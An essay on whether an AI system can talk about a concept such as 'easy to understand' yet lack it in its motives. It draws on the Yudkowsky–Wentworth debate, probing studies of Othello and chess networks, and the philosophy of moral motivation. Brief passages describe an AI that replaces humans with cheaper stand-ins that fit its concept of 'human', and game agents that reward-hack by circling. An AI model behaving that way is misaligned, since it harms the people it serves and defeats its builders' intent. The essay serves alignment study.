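# Whether an AI system can lack a concept in its motivations, and how interpretability could find a concept the system does not natively use

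## The question and where it came from

A modern AI system learns most of what it can do from human writing, and it can usually predict which explanations people will find easy to understand. This does not establish whether ease of understanding affects what the system itself pursues or avoids. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, a system's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to model the world and choose its actions. Researchers disagree about how closely a capable AI's ontology would resemble a human one, and therefore about whether a system could talk fluently about a concept that people use constantly but that is absent from its own workings.

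### Yudkowsky's example

The example of "easy to understand" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He gave it in a June 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a LessWrong forum post by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might draw the boundary of "easy to understand" in a different place from people, but that it might also have no such concept at all, "because easiness isn't in the environment" and the AI has nothing like effort.

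When a person calls a proof easy, they are describing both the proof and their own experience of it, including how long they had to concentrate and how soon they tired. Without the concentration and fatigue, it is unclear what would make "easy" a single concept. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might instead sort problems by how well each of seven different categories of method works on them, or might only distinguish what it can predict at all from what it cannot. A system of the first kind might register that brute search works well on a problem and algebra works poorly, without ever combining the seven readings into a single verdict of "easy". But he added that "easy to understand" is plausibly a general enough notion that the AI might have some counterpart to it.

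He expected the overlap between an AI's concepts and human ones to vary by the kind of concept, and he placed the example at the extreme where they differ most. He expected noticeable overlap where a system is only predicting the natural world, and he would not have been surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them. In his view, human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, roughly the disposition of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. He thought most people overlook this dependence because they project the boundary onto the environment, so that easiness seems to be a property of the proof.

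Readers of the post asked which concepts count as reflective. One participant in the discussion listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another objected to "marriage", arguing that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might hold that two people had never married, while a neighbour would say that they had. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the priest and the neighbour apply different rules, and anyone can write down both rules without describing either person's brain. Specifying what is easy for the priest to understand does require describing the priest.

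### The disagreement behind it

Wentworth published his post on June 10, 2024, a day before Yudkowsky's comment. He was looking for the smallest change to his own beliefs, which he calls a delta, that would turn them into something like Yudkowsky's. He compares it to a difference in one parameter between two copies of a program, which makes them produce many different results. His best guess was that the parameter in this case is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that Yudkowsky basically rejects it.

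Wentworth himself proposed the hypothesis, which is that many different minds modelling the same world will converge on largely the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post whose author rejects the hypothesis, defines an abstraction as a comparatively small summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction. It counts an abstraction as natural if a wide variety of cognitive systems would arrive at it.

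Wentworth's standard illustration is a box of gas, which he uses again in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research programme. The molecules collide chaotically, and every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only facts about the starting arrangement that still help to predict the gas are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which the collisions don't change. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with those quantities, because the collisions have made everything else useless for prediction. In much of his mathematical work, on what he calls natural latents, Wentworth tries to work out when other systems behave in the same way.

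The gas example gives good reason to expect shared concepts at the predictive end of Yudkowsky's gradation, but much less reason to expect them at the reflective end, because no physical process forces every observer towards the concept "easy for me". A commenter on *The Plan* made nearly the same objection. The commenter granted that natural abstractions exist, but argued that concepts that depend on a particular mind architecture are an exception, and that "love" and "humor" may be natural for people and less so for an AI.

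Wentworth cares about the hypothesis because so many proposals for controlling AI depend on it. In his 2024 post he imagined an extreme case in which nobody can translate human concepts into an AI's ontology at all, perhaps because a faithful translation would be too long to fit in the system. An instruction would then mean something different to the AI than to the person giving it. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever fits its own category of "human", and might replace people with something that also fits but needs fewer resources. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, would find at best rough correlations that break down in new conditions. Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He added that this case is a simplification, and that a more realistic worry is a translation that exists but is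 so long that builders would need very high precision to instil it. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a faithful translation of manageable length, and the proposals are worth trying again. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10 to 20 per cent.

Yudkowsky did not accept that the hypothesis explained most of their disagreement. He guessed that more of it came from his separate doubt about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in whichever direction its builders choose, even where a short translation of that direction exists. Wentworth answered that he does not expect machine-learning training to manage this either. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore never rested only on a missing concept, and evidence that AI systems share human concepts would not address his other doubt.

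### An earlier and stronger version

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had made the claim with far less reserve. Item 33 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, describes the AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says its thoughts are not built from human concepts. He wrote that nobody knew what GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was thinking, and that its thoughts would very likely not translate into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers that make up the model. Item 32 gives some of the reasoning. Words only trace people's real thoughts, so a system that learns from human text gets the outer surface of human thinking, and what lies beneath that surface is not in any dataset.

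A reader of Wentworth's post compared the two statements and found a stark contrast, because an AI that is alien through and through should not have recognisable thoughts about electrons. The reader was careful about what to infer from this. Yudkowsky has called himself "not particularly happy" with the list, he wrote the comment within a day and in the middle of a conversation, and it is unclear whether he had changed his mind. Another participant took item 33 to be mostly about how thinking works deep in a mind, which looks nothing like the sentences a person notices in their head.

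The 2024 version is more useful because its parts can be tested separately. Finding an electron concept in a network would refute item 33 if read literally, but it would not affect the claim about "easy to understand".

### Learned systems and the tools for looking inside them

Nobody writes the rules that a learned system follows. Engineers set up a neural network, a program that computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs score well on some task. A large language model has billions of these parameters, and its basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. The engineers choose the task and the data, but not which concepts the trained network uses.

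When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. These numbers are the network's internal activity, and they change with every input, whereas the parameters normally stay fixed after training. If the network uses a concept, such as the concept of electrons or of ease, that concept must affect this activity somewhere.

An AI system's ontology is the set of distinctions its computation makes and relies on. It is not stored as a list that an engineer could read. For example, two programs could forecast the same storm, one by tracking fronts and the other by tracking a million parcels of air. Only the first would have fronts in its ontology, though an observer could work out the fronts from the parcels.

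A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a named concept in a network's internal activity. Researchers might collect explanations that people have rated easy or hard, record the activity each produces, train the classifier on some of them, and check whether it can sort the rest. If it can, the concept is decodable, but the network itself may not use what the classifier found.

Researchers test whether it does with an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal activity. They might strengthen or erase the pattern the probe picked out, then check whether the network's behaviour changes. A relevant change in behaviour is evidence that the network was using the pattern.

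Probes need a concept that the researcher can already name, but a sparse autoencoder lets researchers search without one. It is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The autoencoder learns these features during training, and people label them afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate each one.

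In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader cited work with sparse autoencoders as evidence in his favour. Anthropic had extracted features from a middle layer of its model Claude Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge had connections to Alcatraz, San Francisco and other bridges. OpenAI had done similar work on models up to GPT-4. Most of the results looked like obvious human concepts, and the reader thought this settled the question.

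The first author on OpenAI's GPT-4 paper replied that people heavily overrate how explainable such features are. If a label is good, the feature is active when the label applies and inactive when it does not. The OpenAI researchers had found a neuron in GPT-2, an earlier model, that seemed to stand for the word "stop", but it was inactive for most occurrences of the word and responded instead to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Features also tend to look easy to interpret in the texts that activate them most strongly and much harder to interpret in the rest. Another limitation raised in the exchange was that OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million features, recovered only about 10 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the computing power needed to train a model equally good at predicting text.

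These replies weaken the evidence in both directions, because the part nobody has extracted could be familiar or strange. Another reason the bridge feature cannot decide the question about ease is that bridges and cities are things in the world, and Yudkowsky expected the most overlap in how an AI predicts the world.

### Two questions

The first question is whether a concept can be missing from the motives of a system that can talk about it. Participants in the same discussion considered an imaginary AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. Its model contains simulated humans, so it can predict which explanation a class will call easy, but its own reasoning never uses the concept of ease. A sceptic objected that to answer people's questions the AI would surely have to think in their terms temporarily, as a physicist sets relativity aside to solve a mechanics problem. The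 reply was that the AI could simulate the effects of each sound it might make and choose the sounds whose effects it wants. Nobody in the discussion expected a real system to work like this, and the example supports only the claim that a concept could be missing in principle.

A more realistic case comes from another commenter, who expected any efficient predictor of human behaviour to contain human values as fairly explicit variables, because people's values help to explain what they do. The commenter saw little reason for those variables to be related, in a way people would like, to the AI's own values. The AI would then have the concept descriptively, for predicting people, but might lack it motivationally, as something that affects what it pursues, avoids or weighs in choosing. For example, it would have the concept "easy for a human" but might not have the concept "easy for me".

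A probe for "easy to understand" will probably succeed on any good language model, because predicting human text includes predicting what people find easy. Its success would not show whether the system applies the concept to its own work or only uses it to model people. Finding a concept that the system uses and humans lack is even harder. If a system sorts problems into seven kinds by how they yield to attempts to solve them, no human language has words for those kinds, and a researcher would have to notice them in the system's internal activity before training a probe to detect them.

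## What makes a concept native to a system

Two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9 that neither has picked before. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game has no board, but it is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, as the following magic square shows.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and these eight lines are the only ways to make 15 from three different numbers in that range. Picking 2 is therefore the same move as marking the top left corner.

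Two programs could play this game in different ways. The number player stores the numbers it holds and looks for one that would bring a pair up to 15. The grid player stores marks on a board and scans the rows, columns and diagonals for a line it could complete. The two can play each other using a translation between numbers and squares. If both follow the same strategy, nobody could tell from the moves alone which program made them.

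Changing the rules would distinguish the two players. Suppose diagonals no longer count. The grid player skips two of the lines it scans and otherwise plays as before. The number player has no diagonals to skip, but someone who knows both games can define them in its terms as the winning triples made of 5 and two even numbers, 2-5-8 and 4-5-6. The number player can obey the new rule once it has this exception, but it now has to check whether numbers are even, which it never needed to do before.

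Without the translation, the number player would have to learn the rule from results, for example by seeing that 2-5-8 no longer wins. In terms of sums, 2-5-8 is as similar to 1-5-9 and 3-5-7 as it is to 4-5-6, because each consists of 5 and two numbers equally far above and below 5. The player might conclude that no triple containing 5 wins any more. It would then stop blocking 1-5-9, the middle row of the square, and lose to it.

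The grid player has the same trouble if the target becomes 16. The number player only has to change one number in its program. But every line on the grid adds up to 15, so none of the eight lines wins anymore, and the grid player has to learn eight scattered shapes instead.

### Four grades of having a concept

A concept is native to a system when the system's own computation represents and uses it. "Diagonal" is native to the grid player and "sum" to the number player.

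A concept is derivable when the system does not use it but someone can define it from the system's native concepts. "Diagonal" is derivable for the number player, and its definition is short. The length matters because almost anything about the board becomes derivable with a long enough definition. Wentworth had this kind of worry about very long translations.

A concept is decodable if a probe can recover it. A probe that reads the number player's memory could learn to flag every diagonal, though the program never checks for one. A concept can also be decodable without being derivable. If the number player stores its numbers in the order it picked them, a probe can recover which came first, although "first" can't be defined in terms of sums. "My opponent won the last game on a diagonal" is derivable, because it can be defined in the number player's terms, but no probe can recover it if the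 program clears its memory between games.

In the weakest grade, a system has a concept only as a word. A programmer could give the number player a stored sentence, "a diagonal joins two opposite corners", to print whenever somebody asks. Nothing would connect the sentence to the numbers, so the program could repeat the new rule about diagonals correctly and then claim a win with 2, 5 and 8. A language model's grasp of a word is unlikely to be this weak, because using a word well in new sentences usually requires keeping track of something in the text.

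The grades help separate what people might mean when they say an AI has the concept of ease. Yudkowsky's system, for example, has seven readings, one for each kind of method. An observer could define "easy" as "at least one of the seven works quickly", so the concept is derivable, and a probe given the seven readings could probably decode it. But the concept is not native, because the system itself never combines the readings.

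### Harding's three criteria

Anyone can read the number player's program and see which concepts it uses. With a trained network, researchers need a standard for what counts as representing something. *Use and usability* (2026) surveys how different sciences use the word "representation". The loosest standard in the survey counts any internal state that carries information about a thing, even if the information has no effect on behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the number player's memory represents diagonals. This standard describes decodable concepts but is too loose to pick out native ones.

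Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes more demanding tests for representation in a network, one for each of three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. She offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary and sufficient. She asks whether h, the internal activity at one layer, represents some property Z of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. The layers above turn h into an output.

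**Information.** The activity must carry information about the property. In the notation of information theory,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activity, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, the standard measure of how bad its predictions are, can never be lower than H(Z | h). A successful probe therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits. A failed probe guarantees nothing, since the information may be there in a form that this probe cannot read. Anyone who wants to show that a network lacks a concept runs into this asymmetry.

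The system must **use** the information to perform its task. To test this, Harding would alter the network's activity so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the network relied on the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a network continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a 99 per cent probability and "are" 1 per cent. If erasing information about grammatical number moves both to 50 per cent, the network was using that information. If the network instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention has disturbed something else, because the verb is still singular.

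Researchers don't know how the upper layers read the activity, so erasing what one probe detects may miss the copy the network relies on. Harding therefore requires the intervention to work against every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. No experiment can check all of them, and she treats the requirement as an ideal that experiments approach to varying degrees.

**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the state to be wrong. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher can shift the model's activity towards "noun" without changing anything else. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the explanation was right.

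This criterion also provides a way to explain failures. Suppose the number player has a bug that stores 7 as 9, so its memory misrepresents that pick. When it holds 2, 4 and 7, it wrongly claims a win, and correcting the stored number removes the mistake. The number player could not misrepresent a diagonal this way, because no part of its computation has the function of representing diagonals correctly. Networks can fail like this without a bug. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost implements a procedure but treats two different inputs as the same. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents these inputs, and this may explain why it gives the wrong label.

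*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the three criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves and so do not belong in a test for representation. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes her claims less general. That tie is useful for the question of ease, though, because a language model could use information about ease when predicting a pupil's reply but not when proving a theorem. If we ignored the task, we could only say that the concept is present or absent.

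Experiments have found information in networks without showing that the networks use it. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, built an artificial set of pictures in 18 classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a style of edge. The image networks they tested usually labelled the pictures correctly. Simple classifiers could detect each ingredient in the networks' internal activity, and removing one ingredient left the others intact. But the networks failed the remaining test, in which removing an ingredient should reduce performance to chance on the classes that contain it and not affect performance on the others. The removal tool may explain the failure, since it removed only the most prominent trace of each ingredient, and Lovering and Pavlick treat the causal question as open.

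Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering that part removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction. This standard is close to the first two of Harding's criteria. After reviewing the evidence, he thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that humans do not use. He also discusses Boge's proposal that networks learn only "functional concept proxies", which can stand in for concepts in certain contexts but lack their meaning and their connections to other concepts. The number player's exception for "5 and two even numbers" is a fair example, since it can replace "diagonal" in this game but would be useless on a larger board.

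### The Othello network

The best-known case of researchers looking for one concept and finding another comes from Othello, a two-player board game with black and white discs on an 8 by 8 grid. A player must place each disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Each transcript listed only the squares played, in order. There were 60 possible squares, because the other four hold discs from the start. The training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent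 of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then looked for the board inside the model by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They first tried linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. The error rate was still above 20 per cent at best, compared with about 27 to 29 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, got the error down to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board internally, but not in a simple linear form.

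To test whether the model used this board, they gave it a partial game, chose a square and adjusted the model's internal activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because otherwise those layers would use traces of the old board. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, against 2.68 without the intervention. It did equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

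At this point "black" and "white" looked native, because the probes could detect them and changing them changed the moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used probes on the same trained network to classify each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by color.

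| Labels the probe had to predict | Kind of probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer (%) | Best accuracy at any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The linear probe's score of 75 per cent, in the first row, shows that it had learned almost nothing about colour. According to Li and colleagues, about 53 per cent of squares are empty at a typical moment, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76 per cent.

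A little algebra explains why. Write m = +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and t = +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. My disc is black if I am black, and your disc is black if I am white. In Nanda and colleagues' scheme, "mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. So "black" is fully recoverable from "mine" and whose turn it is, but only by multiplying, and no weighted sum of m and t can do the same job. Such a sum would have to come out high when m and t agree, at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and low when they differ, at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). But the average of the first pair is (0, 0), and so is the average of the second, so the sum would have to be both high and low at the same point. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself.

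Under the four grades, "mine" is native to the network and "black" is derivable. This changes how to read the original interventions, because at any given moment in a game, turning a black disc white is the same as turning a "mine" disc into a "yours" disc, or the reverse. Li and colleagues were changing "mine" but described it as changing color. An intervention on a concept the network does not use can therefore succeed if that concept changes together with one the network does use. Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties unchanged addresses this problem, but only if researchers think to check the right property.

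Nanda and colleagues had better evidence for "mine" than the probe scores. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to the current one, attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. A network that builds its board from "mine" and "yours" could be expected to work this way. Their interventions were also simpler than the earlier ones. They only added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activity. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than with the earlier method, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

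They also found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, a concept the original study had not looked for. A linear probe can reliably read this from the middle layers. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a square reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped, so the network makes some use of the information. Nanda and colleagues called the finding unexpected because the network has too few layers to update a board one move at a time over a whole game.

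Even the concept of the board was only partly native to the network. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Interventions on the board in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network was still using it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, expects this of deep learning generally. He argues that a network's competence is often spread over fragments that each work locally, and that what it learns often does not match the natural variables of its subject.

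Later work on Othello has mostly strengthened the case for "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, so this is the natural way for the network to describe the board. It also reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes several studies as showing that the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it, though this summary leaves out the late-game shortcuts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. The result therefore does not depend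 on one design, but all seven models learned the same game from the same kind of transcript.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are easy to understand, and any Othello player could have proposed them, but it took a second team to try them. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give an example from physics. Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance between two objects, so a network that computes gravity might contain a neuron that tracks the square. A researcher looking for distance would call this a distorted, nonlinear representation, but for computing gravity, plain distance may be the distorted one.

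### Human chess concepts, layer by layer

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, appears to show that a chess network moves away from human concepts as it processes a position. The network has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. The team examined six concepts from chess teaching, including control of the centre, open files and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where pawns protect a knight). They used a standard set of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by concept, and added 240 of their own from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless.

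Lomasov and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to distinguish positions with a concept from positions without it, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. In standard chess, the most accurate kind, which looks for a small set of informative neurons, scored between 77 and 86 per cent depending on the concept. Accuracy for well-defined concepts was about 80 to 85 per cent in the early layers, but by layer 15 it had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The researchers conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that the deeper ones drift towards "alien representations".

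They also tested probes trained on standard chess on the Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre. The abstract puts the drop at 10 to 20 per cent, but the full results show falls of between about 1 and 12 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network memorises patterns and does not grasp the principle. That reading is plausible, since the network also plays much worse at Chess960. But a probe trained on one kind of position can fail on another even if the network uses the same concept in both, because the probe may have learned to detect something that only accompanied the concept in its training positions.

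The decline across layers is hard to interpret, and "alien" may be too strong a word. The early layers are close to the raw position, and an outpost depends on where the pieces stand, so a probe might work it out from the position even if the network never does. The study included no interventions, so its high scores show only that the concepts can be decoded. It also compared layers within one network, not stronger players with weaker ones, so it does not directly support the claim that a network becomes less human as it gets better at chess.

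The low scores at layer 15 also have more than one possible explanation. The network may have used the concept of an outpost in its middle layers to choose a move and then discarded it. Or the concept may still be there in a form that these probes cannot detect, just as linear probes could not detect "black" in the Othello network.

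## What it means to have a concept in a motivational sense

A network that plays a board game uses almost everything it computes to choose a move, so representing a concept is hard to separate from acting on it. A language model also predicts what people will say and do. It could use the concept "easy to understand" whenever it predicts a pupil's reply, which would make the concept native. It could still lack the concept in the motivational sense if nothing it tries to achieve depends on whether something is easy to understand.

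### Changing one belief and watching the choice

Suppose a system has to choose between two drafts of an explanation, A and B. Change only whether the system takes draft B to be easy to understand, and leave everything else it takes to be true about the drafts as it was. The concept motivates the system if this changes how likely it is to choose B, and does so for that reason. As a formula,

effect of ease = P(chooses B | takes B to be easy) − P(chooses B | takes B to be hard)

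with all else equal. A positive number means the system leans towards ease, and a negative number means it leans away.

Philosophers observe that a person's motivation ordinarily changes when her moral judgement does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a woman judges it right to keep a promise rather than help a stranger in need, and she feels moved to keep it. If she changes her mind, she will ordinarily become motivated to help the stranger instead. Another example is a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible. People would expect her to stop protesting, which makes sense only if her judgement was part of why she protested.

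A single choice that does not change proves little, because other considerations may outweigh the concept. Say a system scores drafts by the rule

score = 3 × accuracy + 0.2 × ease

where accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and ease is 1 for an easy draft and 0 for a hard one. Draft A is hard and has an accuracy of 0.9, so it scores 2.7. Draft B has an accuracy of 0.8, so it scores 2.6 if it is easy and 2.4 if it is hard, and loses either way. But if B's accuracy were 0.85, it would score 2.75 or 2.55, and its ease would decide the matter. Anyone who wants to show that a system lacks the motive has to try many choices, including close ones.

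The test should also exclude choices about what to call things. If someone asks the system whether draft B is easy, changing its beliefs about the draft will change its answer from "no" to "yes", but this shows only that the system can report whether something is easy.

The words "for that reason" are needed because concepts tend to change together. When researchers flipped black discs in the Othello network, they also flipped "mine" and "yours", which were the concepts the network used. Similarly, making a draft easier to read often makes it shorter, so a system that only favors short drafts could pass a careless test of whether it favors readable ones.

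A system might also care about ease only for the sake of something else. If it pursues high ratings and raters like easy drafts, ease affects its choices, but the effect disappears once researchers hold the expected rating fixed. Such a system still has the concept motivationally by the definition used here, though it would stop favoring easy drafts if raters stopped rewarding them.

The moral philosopher Michael Smith made a similar distinction about people. He argued that good people care directly about justice and the welfare of those they love, and that caring about these only because they are "right" would be a fetish. His opponents reply that people can have both kinds of concern. One of them, Sigrun Svavarsdottir, adds that a wish to help someone may begin as part of a general wish to be moral and later operate independently of it. An AI's interest in ease could conceivably change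 in the same way, so knowing how the interest began would not be enough to determine what it is now.

### Easy for whom?

Describing things with a concept is different from being motivated by it, and a system could do either when applying the concept to other people or to itself. That makes four abilities, which a system could have in almost any combination.

| | Easy for people | Easy for the system itself |
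|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | It predicts which of two proofs a class will find easier. | It predicts which of two problems it will solve in fewer steps. |
| Motivational | It rewrites a paragraph because it expects readers to get lost. | It switches to another method because it expects the first to be hard for it. |

To write clearly, a system has to know what makes readers lose track of the argument, and it has to prefer text that doesn't do this. It can do both without any notion of "hard for me". Yudkowsky's claim that an AI has nothing like effort is about that notion, so even if he is correct, it does not follow that the AI will write badly or ignore its readers' difficulties.

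The columns are easy to confuse because people so often infer one from the other. A teacher who wonders whether a proof is too hard for her class may start by asking how hard she would have found it at their age. But she can also learn from marking homework that her pupils make mistakes with minus signs, long after she has forgotten what making those mistakes was like. A system that has read millions of pupils' mistakes could rely entirely on the second method.

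A system can also have either of the two abilities on the right without the other. It might forecast its own error rate accurately and still work through a list of problems in the order it received them. A simple program that abandons a method after a thousand failed steps responds to something like its own difficulty, but it cannot predict which problems will be difficult.

### Five ways a concept can be missing from motives

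Imagine five writing assistants, none of which is moved by "easy for readers".

- One has no concept of ease at all. It imitates popular textbooks, which happen to be easy to read, and it would imitate obscure ones just as readily.
- One can predict exactly where readers will get lost, but the prediction has no effect on what it writes.
- One pursues a proxy, such as short sentences. This works well until it has to explain something that needs a long sentence.
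- One has several concepts where people have one. It gives separate weight to familiar words, to the number of steps a reader must keep in mind, and to reading time.
- One pursues whatever people call "easy". If readers praise a page of bullet points as easy and then fail a quiz on it, this assistant goes on writing bullet points.

An observer who saw only ordinary requests might think that most of these assistants cared about ease. Telling them apart requires cases where ease occurs without the things that usually accompany it, or where those things occur without ease. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, has produced clear examples of the third kind. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes video-game systems that found ways to collect reward without playing as their designers intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely.

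The assistant with several concepts is the hardest to classify. In most cases its three weights would lead it to the same choices as a concern for ease, and an observer could define much of "easy" in terms of its concepts. The choices would differ when something is difficult for a reason that none of the three covers. For example, a page in tiny print may have familiar words, few steps and little text, so the assistant would have no reason to avoid it. Whether this counts as lacking the motive or having a rough version of it depends partly on how often such cases arise.

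### Using a word in inverted commas

The assistant that pursues whatever people call "easy" uses the word in what the moral philosopher R. M. Hare called the "inverted commas" sense, in which a speaker reports what others would call good or wrong without making the judgement. In the encyclopedia's example, an unrepentant criminal calls his crime "wrong" in court and feigns remorse only because he hopes for a shorter sentence.

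Lenman's *The Externalist and the Amoralist* (1999) treats such remarks as claims about a society's conventions and notes that a speaker may be very good at making them. An atheist, for example, can interpret Scripture better than believers do. Skill with a word, even in new and disputed cases, is therefore poor evidence that the concept moves the speaker. The same applies to a language model's skill with "easy".

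Lenman thinks someone who only reports what others call good can't depart as far from common usage as someone with moral views of their own. Similarly, people can hold very strange religious views of their own, such as his example that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, but nobody could make sense of this as an interpretation of St Paul. This difference might help in studying AI systems. A system that judged for itself how easy a text is could keep insisting that the text is hard when every reader has called it easy, whereas one that only reported usage would have to agree with them. This is weak evidence, though, because a system that judges for itself would also defer to unanimous readers if it were modest.

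Lenman argues that not everyone could use a word in inverted commas. If everybody meant by "good" only what other people consider good, they would mean what other people think other people consider good, and so on without end. A language model can use "easy" to mean what people call easy because people use the word in its ordinary sense. The regress would matter in practice only if systems learned the word mainly from one another.

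Another of Lenman's examples resembles Yudkowsky's. He imagines aliens who do not eat or do anything similar, and whose scientists study a property that happens to belong to exactly the foods people find delicious. Lenman denies that the aliens are studying deliciousness, because they lack that concept and could not know that these foods are delicious.

His aliens have never heard of the animals on Earth, but a language model has learned from a great deal of writing by people who enjoy food, so it can represent deliciousness as something that eaters experience. It would have the concept descriptively and apply it to others, but it would lack the concept for its own case.

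### Whether a moral judgement must motivate

Some philosophers would deny that a person who is unmoved by "wrong" has the concept at all. Motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least slightly motivated to avoid it. Externalists hold that the connection is contingent, though it may rest on something deep in human nature, such as sympathy. They think there could be an amoralist, someone who makes the same moral judgements as everyone else and doesn't care. Internalists reply that the amoralist must be insincere, confused about the concept, or using "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong.

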